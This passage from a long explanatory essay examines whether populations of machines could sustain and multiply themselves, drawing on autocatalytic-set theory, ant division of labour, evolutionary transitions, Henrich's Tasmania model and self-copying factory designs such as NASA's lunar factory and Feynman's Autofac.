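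Suppose that miners turn ore into steel, and that fabricators turn steel and an electronic controller into either a new miner or a new fabricator. Ore is the only food. No process makes controllers, so both assembly processes are removed. Mining doesn't use up controllers, but it needs miners, which no remaining process can build, so it is removed too. That leaves no processes, and the set fails. If controllers also count as food, every process stays and the set passes.

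So the result depends on what counts as food. For the removal test, ore and sunlight count, but chips from a factory staffed by humans don't.

Self-supporting sets needn't be rare. *A formal model of autocatalytic sets emerging in an RNA replicator system* (2012) reports that in a standard model, in which short chains of molecules join and split, such sets are very likely to exist once each molecule catalyses between one and two reactions on average. This doesn't show that machines with one or two jobs each would form a self-supporting set if there were enough types of them, because the model assigns catalysts at random among a huge number of possible reactions, many of which lead to the same product. There are far fewer ways to make a microchip, so a set of machines could still lack a necessary job even if each machine could do two.

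Getting started is also harder for machines than for molecules. If two molecules catalyse each other's formation, one must first form without its catalyst. Hordijk notes that this only delays the start, because reactions also happen slowly without catalysts, and one such reaction is enough. Lathes don't form by chance, so people would have to build the first press or the first lathe. If every lathe and every press later broke down, the set would not restart by itself.

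### How fast the machines would multiply

A set that passes Hordijk's test may still die out, since the test doesn't involve rates. According to *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), the reactions in such a set can in principle maintain its molecules against dilution and decay, given food, energy and enough of those molecules to start with. For machines, the equivalent of decay is wear, and we can calculate whether production keeps up with it.

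This example uses the miners and fabricators again, with invented figures, and leaves out the controllers for now. A miner yields 10 tonnes of steel a year. A fabricator turns 5 tonnes into one machine of either type and can make up to four machines a year. Machines wear out at a steady rate of 20% a year. Ore is unlimited, and new machines start work at once.

With two miners to every fabricator, the miners yield 20 tonnes of steel a year, exactly what the fabricator needs to build four machines. Three machines therefore make four, so gross output is 4/3 of a machine per machine a year. Any other ratio gives less. With equal numbers, for example, each fabricator gets only enough steel for two machines and is idle half the time, so gross output falls to one machine per machine a year.

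After subtracting wear, the number of machines, N, grows at the rate

dN/dt = (4/3 − 0.2)N ≈ 1.13N.

This is exponential growth. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 1.13, or 0.61 years (about 7 months). Two out of every three new machines must be miners to keep the ratio right, so something has to determine which kind to build, even if it is only a fixed rule.

The population has a wide margin for error. At the same ratio, each miner's yield could fall from 10 tonnes to 1.5 before production fell to the rate of wear. But miners alone or fabricators alone would make no new machines and would wear out.

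Now suppose each machine needs one 5-kilogram controller that the population can't make. An outside supplier can provide 1,000 a year, nobody stores any, and a controller can't be reused once its machine wears out. A machine contains 5 tonnes of steel, so the controller is about a thousandth of the machine's mass, and the population is 99.9% closed by mass.

At first this makes no difference. When the population reaches 750, however, it needs all 1,000 controllers a year, and from then on it can't make more than 1,000 machines a year however much steel it has. Growth becomes

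dN/dt = 1,000 − 0.2N,

which reaches zero when N is 5,000. At that size, 1,000 machines wear out every year and 1,000 new ones replace them. The table shows both cases, starting from 20 miners and 10 fabricators.

| Year | Machines if the population makes every part | Machines if it imports 1,000 controllers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 8,700 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 2.5 million | 4,000 |
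| 15 | 720 million | 4,600 |

Ore, energy or space would run short at some point, so the middle column is not a forecast. But the two populations are identical apart from one part.

The population's ceiling is the yearly supply of controllers divided by the rate of wear. The miners' yield and the fabricators' speed don't affect it. At 5,000 machines, the population could build almost 6,700 a year if it had the controllers, so about 85% of its capacity goes unused, and faster fabricators would only increase that share. Closure by mass doesn't affect the ceiling either. Redesigning the controller to weigh 500 grams would raise closure to 99.99%, but the population would still stop at 5,000. This matters when reading the closure figures that engineers give for real designs.

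If people make the controllers and the supply stops, the population halves about every 3.5 years. It falls from 5,000 machines to 50 in 23 years, even though the miners and fabricators work as well as ever and there is plenty of steel. Such a population therefore fails the removal test.

The assumption that old controllers are scrap matters a good deal. If the machines could recover half of them, the ceiling would rise to 10,000 machines and the population would take about seven years to halve after the supply stopped. If they could reuse all of them indefinitely, there would be no ceiling, but the population would still grow by only 1,000 machines a year. A stockpile would also delay the decline. Ten thousand controllers weigh only 50 tonnes and would keep 5,000 machines going for ten years.

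If the supplier increased its output of controllers by 3% a year, the machine population would eventually grow by 3% a year, although it could otherwise double every 7 months. A type of part that the machines can't make therefore doesn't always stop growth, but in the long run everything else can grow only as fast as the supply of that part.

The machines can return to their original growth only by making controllers themselves. This would add at least one new type of machine to the set, and probably hundreds, each needing its own parts and upkeep. A chip plant can't be built at a thousandth of its normal size to serve 5,000 robots, so a population might have to be very large before it could make its own chips.

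### Surprises, copying errors and new designs

The calculation does not include unexpected events. One can represent a flooded mine as a fall in steel yield, and the margin is wide enough that the population would survive most such falls. But the equations do not include a pump to drain the mine or a machine that decides whether to send for one.

The biologist Paul Weiss raised a similar problem in the discussion after von Neumann's lecture. He said that the nervous system copes with an endless variety of damage that nobody could have foreseen, and he doubted that a designer could build in a remedy for every case. Von Neumann replied that designers need to foresee errors only by type. A circuit that tolerates resistors up to 10% off their standard values will survive any disturbance that keeps them within that limit, whatever the cause. This is a good answer for surprises within the design's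 limits. A mine with large pumps can handle a flood from a burst river as well as one from a storm, but the extra pumping capacity won't help if the ore turns out to be a different mineral.

The calculation also treats every new machine as perfect. If a description has a million symbols and the copier gets one in ten million wrong, about 90% of copies will be flawless. But each generation copies the previous one's mistakes, so after 20 generations only about one line of descent in seven will still have the original description.

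Checking can almost eliminate this. Von Neumann gives the example of a machine that makes one error in every 10 billion operations and has to solve a problem that takes a trillion. It will make about 100 errors, so its answer is useless. If three such machines compare results after every operation and go with the majority, they will fail only if two of them go wrong at the same step, and the chance of that happening anywhere in the problem is about one in 33 million. Three copiers that compared every symbol would protect a description just as well.

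The method works only if the machines make their errors independently, and machines that build machines may not. If a fabricator's gauge reads slightly long, the fabricator may pass the fault on to the gauges of every fabricator it builds. Three of its descendants could then compare their work and agree, but all be wrong. Von Neumann also pointed out that a machine that checks for errors makes errors too, and so does a third machine added to check the second. He saw no obstacle in principle to repair, but noted that injured tissue tends to restore itself and metal doesn't. As Taylor and Dorin point out, his scheme has no system for maintaining the machine. It also leaves out fuel and energy.

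Some copying errors would be improvements, and a population that copied its descriptions perfectly could never find them. Von Neumann's machines could evolve, which might change what they pursue as well as what they make. Autocatalytic sets can change too. A large set often contains several smaller ones that could support themselves, and according to *Autocatalytic Sets and Biological Specificity* (2013), this can lead to an evolutionary process in which larger and larger sets emerge.

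It is much less clear whether such a process would keep finding useful designs. Cisneros writes in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2022) that it is still uncertain which features would let an artificial system develop from simple parts into complex ones, as life has. Random changes would also be a wasteful way to improve a steelworks, since most would make it worse and each trial would use tonnes of metal.

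Alternatively, some of the machines could do engineering, but the mathematics gives no reason to include them. A machine that designs better miners makes no steel and assembles nothing. If every such machine were removed from the list, the rest would still pass Hordijk's test and double every 7 months, until the ore changed and they needed a new kind of miner.

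## Living and human societies made of specialists

An ant colony already does much of what a robot civilisation would have to do. It replaces its workers using food it gathers itself, divides the work among them, and passes on its design in genes that natural selection can improve. No ant manages the others, and in some insect societies no member could survive and breed alone. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) points out that the queens of the more advanced termites can't reproduce without their workers, and the workers have lost the ability to have offspring.

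So a whole can run itself even though none of its parts could. As far as anyone knows, no ant has the colony's survival as a goal, which is further evidence that a system can keep going without representing survival as a goal. Whether machines could do the same depends on how living societies manage it and how much of that machines could copy.

### Sharing out work without a manager

Each task in a colony has a stimulus that grows while the task is left undone. Hungry larvae, for example, beg for food. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg, in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (1998), use a simple rule for how a worker responds. The chance that it takes up the task is

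s² / (s² + θ²),

where s is the strength of the stimulus and θ is the worker's threshold for that task. If the stimulus is half the threshold, the chance is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.2. If the two are equal, it is 0.5, and if the stimulus is twice the threshold, it is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

The rule divides work among the ants because the stimulus depends on how much work they have already done. If too few workers feed the larvae, the larvae get hungrier and more workers respond. Workers with low thresholds start first and usually keep the stimulus too weak for the others to join in.

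Suppose small workers have a threshold of 10 for feeding larvae and large workers a threshold of 50. At a stimulus of 10, a small worker has a 50% chance of responding and a large one has a chance of about 4%. If the small workers disappear, the stimulus rises. When it reaches 50, each large worker has a 50% chance of responding, although its threshold hasn't changed and no other ant has given it an order.

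Machines could use the same rule. The fabricators in the last section had to build miners and fabricators in the right ratio, and a fabricator could treat a shrinking stock of steel as its stimulus to build a miner. Routine allocation therefore doesn't need the kind of overseer that Ngo describes. But the rule covers only tasks that already have a stimulus and a threshold. If no machine can detect water, none will start a pump when the mine floods.

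Specialists can also emerge from identical workers. In a model by Theraulaz and colleagues, each worker's threshold for a task falls while the worker does the task and rises while it doesn't. In one simulation, five workers began with the same thresholds for two tasks. Three became specialists in the first task and two in the second, because small chance differences grew. When thresholds rose too quickly in workers not doing the task, no specialists emerged.

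Another simulation suggests that replacing lost specialists takes time. It removed the 50 specialists in one task from a colony of 100 and returned them later. The other 50 workers began to take over the task only if the absence lasted more than about 1,700 time steps. If it lasted more than about 3,700, they tended to keep doing the task even after the specialists came back.

According to *Ants in a Labyrinth* (2011), there is good evidence that ants, bees, wasps and termites have such response thresholds. But thresholds don't fully explain how colonies divide labour. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues tracked the movements of every ant in 120 small colonies of clonal raider ants for *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (2021). Some colonies contained one type of ant, while others were equal mixtures of two genotypes, ages or body sizes.

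Colonies of one genotype spent more time at the nest than colonies of the other, although each had the same work to do. Mixing the genotypes made them behave more alike, mixing ages had no clear effect, and only mixing body sizes made the types behave less alike. If the types had differed only in their thresholds, all the colonies should have done the same average amount of each task, and the two types in a mixed colony should have behaved less alike than they did in separate colonies. Ulrich and colleagues could reproduce all the observed patterns once their model allowed some ants to work more efficiently than others and some larvae to demand more care. An engineer who set only the thresholds of a group of machines might also find that they divided the work in unexpected ways.

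### What happens when specialists disappear

In experiments published in 1984, the biologist E. O. Wilson tested how a colony copes with the loss of specialists. He used *Pheidole*, a large genus of ants with two kinds of workers. *The behavioural, chemical, and morphological basis of caste regulation* (Lillico-Ouachour, 2017) describes them as small-bodied minor workers and big-headed soldiers, whose different builds let them specialise in different tasks. Wilson called the soldiers majors.

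He first compared ten species from the Americas, Asia and Africa. The minors behaved almost identically in all of them, but the majors' repertoires ranged from 4 to 19 kinds of act. Majors tended to do more kinds of act in species where they made up a larger share of the workers.

Wilson then changed the mix of workers in three very different species. Colonies normally have 3 to 20 minors for every major, depending on the species, and he reduced this to less than one. Within an hour, the majors were performing 1.4 to 4.5 times as many kinds of act as before and were 15 to 30 times as active. They replaced at least three-quarters of the activity the colony had lost with its minors. The queen went on laying eggs, and the colony raised larvae to adulthood. When Wilson restored the usual ratio, the majors soon went back to their old behaviour.

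*Fixed response thresholds and the regulation of division of labor* (Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg, 1998) shows that the fixed-threshold rule can account for these observations. Another possible explanation is that majors avoid minors near the larvae, as Wilson reported for one of the three species a year after these observations. When there are few minors, the majors could stay near the larvae and nurse them. A machine would need different sensors for each mechanism, because one depends on detecting unfinished work and the other on detecting other workers.

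Wilson altered the ratio in only three species, all in the laboratory, where the colonies didn't have to fight off enemies at the same time. The increase in the number of acts is also hard to interpret. An ant that is 20 times as active gives an observer many more chances to see rare behaviour, so some of the "new" behaviour may have been there all along. This doesn't affect the finding that the majors kept the colony going.

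A machine with no behaviours beyond its usual task couldn't do what they did. Under the rule, its threshold for every other task is infinite, so its chance of responding is zero however strong the stimulus. For example, a press that only stamps bottle caps would keep stamping them even if the furnace next to it broke down.

A population of such machines could still recover in other ways, by keeping spare machines of every type or by building more of whichever type was missing. Building replacements works only if some of the machines that do the building survive. In the last section's example, the population could replace lost miners as long as it still had fabricators. Wilson's majors could take over raising the young, which is how a colony replaces lost workers. A designer who wanted the same protection might therefore give a few standby machines spare abilities, including the ability to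 build other machines.

### What keeps the parts working for the whole

Few groups of living things become as closely integrated as an ant colony. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry argued in the 1990s that a small number of "major transitions" drove the evolution of complex life. In these transitions, genes joined into genomes, simple cells into complex ones, cells into animals and plants, and insects into colonies. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* (2017) summarises the pattern as units losing the ability to replicate independently.

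West and colleagues add a second condition. Besides depending on one another, the parts must conflict so little that the whole acts almost as a single organism. The parts of an autocatalytic set also depend on one another, but conflict needs more explanation. An ant that laid its own eggs and let others feed the young would have more offspring than one that only worked, so natural selection ought to fill colonies with cheats.

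Kinship is the main reason it doesn't. Suppose a young insect can help its mother raise B extra offspring, at the cost of C offspring of its own. Natural selection favours helping if

rₕB > rₒC,

where rₕ is the helper's genetic relatedness to the offspring it helps to raise and rₒ its relatedness to its own. If the mother mates with only one male for life, the helper is as closely related to its full siblings as to its own young, and both values are 1/2. The condition then becomes B > C, so the helper's genes do best when the family as a whole has the most offspring. If the mother has a new mate each time, the new siblings are only half-siblings, with a relatedness of 1/4, and the helper has to raise more than two of them to make up for each of its own.

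Ants, bees and wasps determine sex in an unusual way, which complicates these figures, but the evolutionary history still fits the basic idea well. According to West and colleagues, insects evolved colonies with workers only where offspring stayed to help parents that mated for life or reproduced asexually. Some species began mating with several partners later, once their colonies were well established.

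The cells of a body are even more closely related, because they all descend from one fertilised egg. A liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through eggs or sperm, which carry the same genes, so a liver cell that served itself at the body's expense would gain nothing in the long run. Without this common origin, cells can cheat, as some do in slime moulds, whose separate cells gather into a single body when conditions are harsh. No group that forms in this way has ever become permanently multicellular.

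Some societies also police their members. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers so efficiently that a worker gains little by laying any. But West and colleagues think policing played a limited part in most transitions, because the most important ones happened in groups that had little conflict to suppress. The suppression is also not always complete. Between 5% and 14% of individuals in *Melipona* bees wastefully compete to become queens, and cells in a body can still turn cancerous.

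Partners from different species can't rely on kinship to keep them co-operating. Some co-operate because the host passes its microbes to its offspring, so the microbes multiply only if the host does. Others use rewards and punishments. Pea and bean plants give more resources to root bacteria that co-operate better, and some squid that house luminous bacteria expel those that fail to glow.

Many of these conflicts need not arise among machines. A lathe doesn't reproduce, so it can't leave more offspring by neglecting its work. The problem would appear if machines carried and copied their own designs. For example, a copying error could make a fabricator build only fabricators with the same error. It would leave far more descendants than a normal fabricator, which spends most of its time building miners. The faulty fabricators would multiply like a tumour, using up the steel and starving the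 whole population.

The nearest equivalent to a germ line would be a master copy of all the designs, which every fabricator had to use. An error in one fabricator's instructions would then disappear when that fabricator wore out. Inspection machines could police the others by comparing each one with the master copy and scrapping any that differed. But an error in the master copy itself would reach every new machine, and any machine that could edit it would have great influence over what the population became.

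Machines that plan or trade raise a different problem, because identical machines may have opposed goals. If two factories run the same purchasing program, and each copy seeks the best price for its own factory, the copies will bargain against each other. Shared genes align the cells of a body only because natural selection has acted on those genes for many generations. A shared design does not by itself align machines, so designers would have to give them compatible objectives or reward them for co-operating.

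Human societies suggest that specialists can depend on one another without complete harmony. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry counted the rise of human societies as a major transition. West and colleagues don't, because people can still reproduce outside any particular group and have plenty of conflicts within it. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuing debate over whether society might come to dominate individuals as a body dominates its cells. Bakers, plumbers and chip designers already supply one another without having the same goals. Adam Smith argued that the butcher, the brewer and the baker provide our dinner because they benefit from the sale. A robot civilisation could rely on trade in the same way, if its machines had something to gain from it.

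### How many members a society needs

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a pin workshop where ten workers split pin-making into about eighteen operations. Some workers did two or three of these, and together the ten made more than 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that none of them could have made twenty a day working alone.

Smith also explained that such specialists don't exist everywhere because the extent of the market limits the division of labour. A nail-maker who produces 1,000 nails a day can make 300,000 in a working year, but a remote part of the Scottish Highlands might not buy even 1,000. Farmers there had to be their own butchers, bakers and brewers.

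The same limit would apply to machines. Suppose a population has 1,000 different jobs to do and keeps one spare for every type of machine. If each type can do only one job, the population needs at least 2,000 machines, however little it has to produce, and many will be idle most of the time. If each type can do ten jobs, 200 machines are enough. So a small robot civilisation would probably need fairly general machines, while a large one could use hyper-specialised ones.

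Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposes another way population size matters. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were perhaps 4,000 Tasmanians, with a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. People in Tasmania made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these became rarer over several thousand years and disappeared from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

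Henrich's explanation is that small groups lose difficult skills through imperfect copying. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, typically by an amount α, but their results vary, and the size of this variation is β. Now and then a learner does better than the teacher by luck or experiment, and becomes the teacher for the next generation. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

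−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from bad copying. The second grows with group size N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally skilled. Skill improves only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577).

A group needs about 620 learners to keep a skill from declining if α is 7 times β, about 1,700 if α is 8 times β, and about 4,600 if it is 9 times. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the easiest of these three skills would still improve, the middle one would go from slow progress to decline, and the hardest would already have been declining before the fall. This matches Henrich's account of Tasmania, where stone tools improved slightly while more complicated tools disappeared.

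Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. They object that the result depends on people copying the best person available, while studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. Henrich had already shown that if people learn from their parents some of the time, skills change more slowly but the critical number stays the same. However, in simulations, his critics found no link between population size and skill when people learn only from a parent, or when they copy whatever is most common.

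The critics also say that bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were fairly easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which were harder. Vaesen and colleagues reviewed eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity, such as a risky environment. Only two found that population size mattered, and neither controlled for specialisation, which could be the real cause. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, who get more practice.

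The Tasmanian case is therefore weak evidence that small populations lose skills by copying them badly. Smith's limit doesn't depend on that case. Machines might avoid Henrich's problem anyway, because they can copy a digital file almost perfectly, which makes α close to zero for anything a file can hold. Lee and Cotra disagree about whether files can hold everything a chip plant's staff know.

### Where living specialists come from

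Living specialists descend from ancestors that could survive and reproduce on their own, which a specialised machine such as a steelworks has never been able to do. The ancestors of ants were solitary wasps, each of which could feed itself and raise its own young. The ancestors of an animal's cells also lived alone. The closest parallel to machines that engineers build separately and then connect is the bacteria that became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy. Those bacteria already differed from their hosts before the two joined, but they too could survive and reproduce on their own.

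Living specialists also keep much of what their ancestors had. In most *Pheidole* species, a larva can become either a minor or a major, depending largely on how the workers raise it. Nearly every cell in our bodies carries the genes for making all the other kinds. This helps to explain why Wilson's majors could do so many tasks they didn't normally do. People are even more flexible, because a pin-maker can learn to bake. A single-purpose machine has no earlier, more general behaviour to fall back on, although engineers could store the designs for the whole population in every machine.

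The parts of a living society also evolved together. Once a transition is complete, natural selection acts on the whole group instead of its separate members, according to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026). Colonies whose workers had badly matched thresholds presumably left fewer descendants, so the colonies we can study are those whose arrangement worked. Engineers could adjust a group of machines much faster than natural selection adjusted ants, and could test many arrangements in simulation. But they would still have to find out which abilities to keep in reserve, without millions of failed colonies to learn from.

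## Factory designs and estimates of how fast robots could multiply

Engineers have designed several sets of machines that could copy themselves, from a 100-tonne factory on the Moon to a 50-kilogram metal shed. Nobody has built any of them, so the copying times are estimates, and some are just assumptions. The designers still had to decide which jobs to give to specialised machines, which to general-purpose ones and which to people.

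### Why factories use specialised machines

In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler argues that humanoid robots are a poor choice for mass production because they are needlessly costly, clumsy and slow. One robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Simpler machines, which few people would call robots, already perform most of the motions in a factory.

Drexler considers a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. If general-purpose robots each make all the motions one after another, 1,000 robots finish, on average, one product in the time that one motion takes. A chain of 1,000 devices working at the same speed, each making a single motion and passing the product on, produces at the same rate. If each device instead costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain costs as much as 10 robots and does the work of 10,000, so it makes 1,000 times as much for the same money.

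These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they assume demand for everything the chain can make. A workshop that needs only five robots' worth of output would do better to buy five robots. Adam Smith's limit on specialisation applies again here, but it rules out only very small factories, since the chain is worth building once demand exceeds a thousandth of its capacity.

The comparison leaves out the cost of designing 1,000 different devices, which Drexler regards as a major bottleneck. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labour once someone has designed the parts and programmed the tools. He expects AI to take over much of this work, and thinks the crucial step is automating the design and construction of the machines that make the products.

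Assembling those machines still takes adaptable hands. Drexler considers such jobs among the hardest to automate, but also among the least important because they come up rarely. That is reasonable for a car factory, where people can build a production line once and run it for years. But in a population of machines that doubles every year, half the machines are always less than a year old, so building machines is most of the work. Drexler answers that if production had to grow enormously, mass-producing the machines needed for mass production would become practical, and that people would help where necessary.

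### A lunar factory that copies itself

Freitas and Merkle describe a calculation that shows why NASA's planners were interested in factories that copy themselves. A working group considered making a million tonnes of solar cells on the Moon. A 100-tonne plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years, at about 170 tonnes a year. If the plant and its copies spent 13 years only making more plants, doubling in number every year, there would be more than 8,000 of them, and they could then make all the cells within a year.

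In 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory that could build a copy of itself. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a 100-tonne "seed" that lands on the Moon and unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt lunar soil into slabs for the floor. Mining robots dig up more soil and take it to a chemical plant, which extracts the elements the factory needs. Other machines cast and cut parts, assembly robots fit them together, and mobile robots install and repair the finished machines. A roof of solar cells provides the power, and a central computer controls everything. Most of these machines are specialised. The mobile robots, which come closest to being general-purpose, account for only 4 of the 100 tonnes.

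The group assumed, rather than calculated, that the factory would take one year to copy itself, and then estimated how large the machines would have to be to make 100 tonnes of factory in that time. The estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes. Most of that range comes from the chemical plant, which could weigh anything from 15 to 76 tonnes. The group called its figures crude and offered the design as a proof of principle.

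Even if the copying time is right, growth depends on how the factories co-operate. If each factory builds its own copy, there will be 512 factories after ten working years, the first of which goes on unpacking the seed. If all of them work together on one new factory at a time, each new factory can start helping sooner. A group of N factories then needs only 1/N of a year to build the next one, so the time to reach N factories is

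1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years.

The number of factories would grow about 2.7-fold each working year instead of doubling, reaching 12,367 after ten working years. In the group's table, each working year takes two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. Both figures therefore apply 20 years after landing.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the group aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. The design includes a 7-tonne plant for making chips. Modern chip factories are far larger, but much simpler chips might be enough for a lunar factory.

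The designers achieved closure in materials largely by reducing what the factory needs. American industry uses 84 chemical elements, some of them very rare on the Moon. A factory that needed the same mixture would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for every kilogram of new factory, and might take centuries to copy itself. The group's design needs only 18 elements and 45 kilograms of soil. Either factory could get more than 90% of its materials from at most 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, so most of the digging is for the last few per cent. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth.

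Adding a machine to make a missing part can also create new gaps, because that machine has parts of its own, which may require yet more machines. The list of parts stops growing only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part. If the designers start with 1,000 parts, they will end up with 2,000 if each part requires 0.5 new ones on average, and 10,000 if each requires 0.9. Freitas and Gilbreath didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

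The group left the role of people open. The central computer might run the factory by itself, people on Earth might control the machines remotely, or a few people might live on site to deal with unforeseen problems. The group estimated that the computer would need 272 billion bits of memory to hold a description of the seed and a map of its site. That is 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card, but nobody has written the description of the seed.

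Another lunar plant design of the period relied on imports from the start. According to the *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980), the plant would copy itself in 90 days, using about four tonnes of specialised or labour-intensive parts from Earth for each copy. Seven doublings would produce 128 plants in less than two years, but the last doubling would need about 256 tonnes of imported parts in 90 days.

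### Starting with machines that can't copy themselves

Landing 100 tonnes on the Moon would be expensive. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with 7.7 tonnes of machines that can't copy themselves. The machines are a power station, five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots.

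These machines would build cruder ones. Lunar metal would be poor at first, so the second generation would weigh 2.5 times as much as the first. Later generations would improve, much as industry on Earth has since the 1700s, except that the engineers would already know what to build. Lunar factories would make 90% of their electronics in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. Metzger and colleagues insist on reaching 100% because, within a few decades, the growing industry would need more chips than anyone could afford to launch from Earth.

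In a spreadsheet model of the plan, each generation lasts two years. When the printers run at full speed, the project needs 41 tonnes of equipment from Earth and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes on the Moon. At half that speed, it needs only 12 tonnes but ends with 156 tonnes. Halving the rate of production makes the final industry about 250 times smaller because the difference compounds over the generations. The effect of less sunlight also compounds, so growth falls more than tenfold if the machines have power 40% of the time instead of 70%.

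Printing speed is a weak point in the model, which assumes that each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour. Commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At those speeds, each generation could take up to ten years to build the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which they think would be fast enough.

People on Earth would operate the robots at first. The signal takes about 2.5 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so the operators would work in a virtual copy of the site and the robots would imitate them. The robots would gradually take over, and by the sixth generation they would need almost no supervision. The estimates leave out the operators' wages and the cost of developing the technology. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) also recommends having people nearby in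 a lunar outpost. The outpost would cost about 22% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station, and developing the machines as well would bring the total to less than 30%. If these figures are right, most of the money would go on the outpost.

Metzger and colleagues avoid the term "self-replicator" because they don't expect a complete set of machines to build another complete set beside it. One laboratory might make the chips for the whole Moon, just as specialised factories supply one another on Earth. The industry would still replicate as a whole. Metzger and colleagues also say that the NASA group did not attempt full closure, which seems wrong given the group's stated goal, although the group did think that imports might make more economic sense at first.

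### The Autofac, and a different AutoFac

Carl Feynman, in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, describes a much smaller device, which he calls an Autofac after the factories in the science-fiction story. It is a metal shed about a metre in each direction and weighs 50 kilograms. Inside, a two-armed robot 30 centimetres tall uses a lathe, a milling machine, a small oven and other tools, each about a fifth of normal size. AI software in a data centre controls it. People feed it 60 kilograms of steel, electronics and other parts, and it builds another Autofac next to itself.

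Feynman estimates the copying time as follows:

- A machinist would need about a year to build all the tools in a machine shop. He takes the price of the tools, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as labour.
- Tools a fifth of the size work five times as fast, because their parts move at the same speed over a fifth of the distance.
- The robot works around the clock, which makes it four times as fast as a machinist.
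- It is also clumsier, which doubles the time.

The result is 1 × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks. A professional machinist agreed with the initial figure of a year, though Feynman calls this agreement weak evidence. He also says he may have forgotten some special machine that helps make machine tools.

One reader suggested starting with something 1,000 times as large as the Autofac, which could include more efficient tools and a wider range of materials. Feynman replied that small machines are better because they copy themselves sooner. A full-size version would weigh 6,250 kilograms and take 25 weeks to copy itself. After two years, the full-size shops would weigh about 100 tonnes in total, and the Autofacs about 50,000 tonnes.

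His robot is a generalist that uses many tools in turn, whereas Drexler would use a long chain of specialised devices. The chain makes far more of one product for the money, but to copy it, the population has to build 1,000 different devices. A small general workshop is inefficient but has much less to copy, so it suits a population that is still small.

By weight, an Autofac needs 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% other materials, including the electronics. Feynman's design supplies the parts an Autofac can't make in a "starter pack" of about one kilogram. That matches the 2%, but the lubricant and cutting fluid would add about three kilograms to the pack. The Autofacs would also need steel and electricity from outside until there were enough of them to build a steel mill and windmills. One mill could supply about 15,000 Autofacs, so even this design would become a society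 of different machines as it grew.

Feynman suggests putting the first Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. At ten doublings a year, there would be about a thousand Autofacs after one year and a billion after three. For the last doubling, people would have to deliver half a billion starter packs in five weeks, or around 14 million a day.

Another reader objected that Feynman underestimates the difficulty of making the starter pack and suggested judging the parts by their market value, or by the number of people needed to make them, instead of by weight. This reader thinks an Autofac with imported electronics has been technically feasible for decades if a person controls it remotely, but wouldn't be competitive. Feynman agreed that the imported parts are far more valuable per kilogram than the steel. Measuring independence by effort seems right, and on that measure the Autofac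 is probably much less than 98% closed.

| Design | Mass at the start | Time per copy | Imports | Role of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year (assumed) | None in the full design; 5–10% by mass in a cheaper one | Remote control, supervision or none |
| Lunar industry built up in stages | 7.7 tonnes, rising to 12–41 tonnes landed in all | 2 years per generation (assumed) | Most electronics at first; none by the sixth generation | Remote control at first, then supervision |
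| Autofac | 50 kg | About 5 weeks | About 1 kg of parts, plus lubricant; steel and power at first | Supplying parts and answering questions |

*AutoFac* (Nitschke and Howard, 2021) uses almost the same name for a different idea, a robot factory and laboratory that designs robots by artificial evolution. People give it a mission, such as mining an asteroid or exploring the deep sea, and an initial stock of materials. The factory tests bodies and control programs in simulation, builds the promising ones and sends the robots out. The robots' sensor readings make the simulation more accurate, and the factory later recycles the robots into a new generation.

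AutoFac would keep changing what it makes, whereas Feynman's shed would make the same machine over and over, so AutoFac is more relevant to how a robot civilisation could improve its designs than to how fast it could grow. Nitschke and Howard prefer a general factory that makes specialised robots. They reject a single robot that can do everything because it would be expensive and there would be no backup if it failed. People would choose the factory's mission, and the factory would choose its own tasks as steps towards it. Nitschke and Howard say that experiments have already demonstrated the necessary technologies, but they acknowledge that robots of this kind need significant advances before they can move around reliably.

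### Estimates of the first doubling

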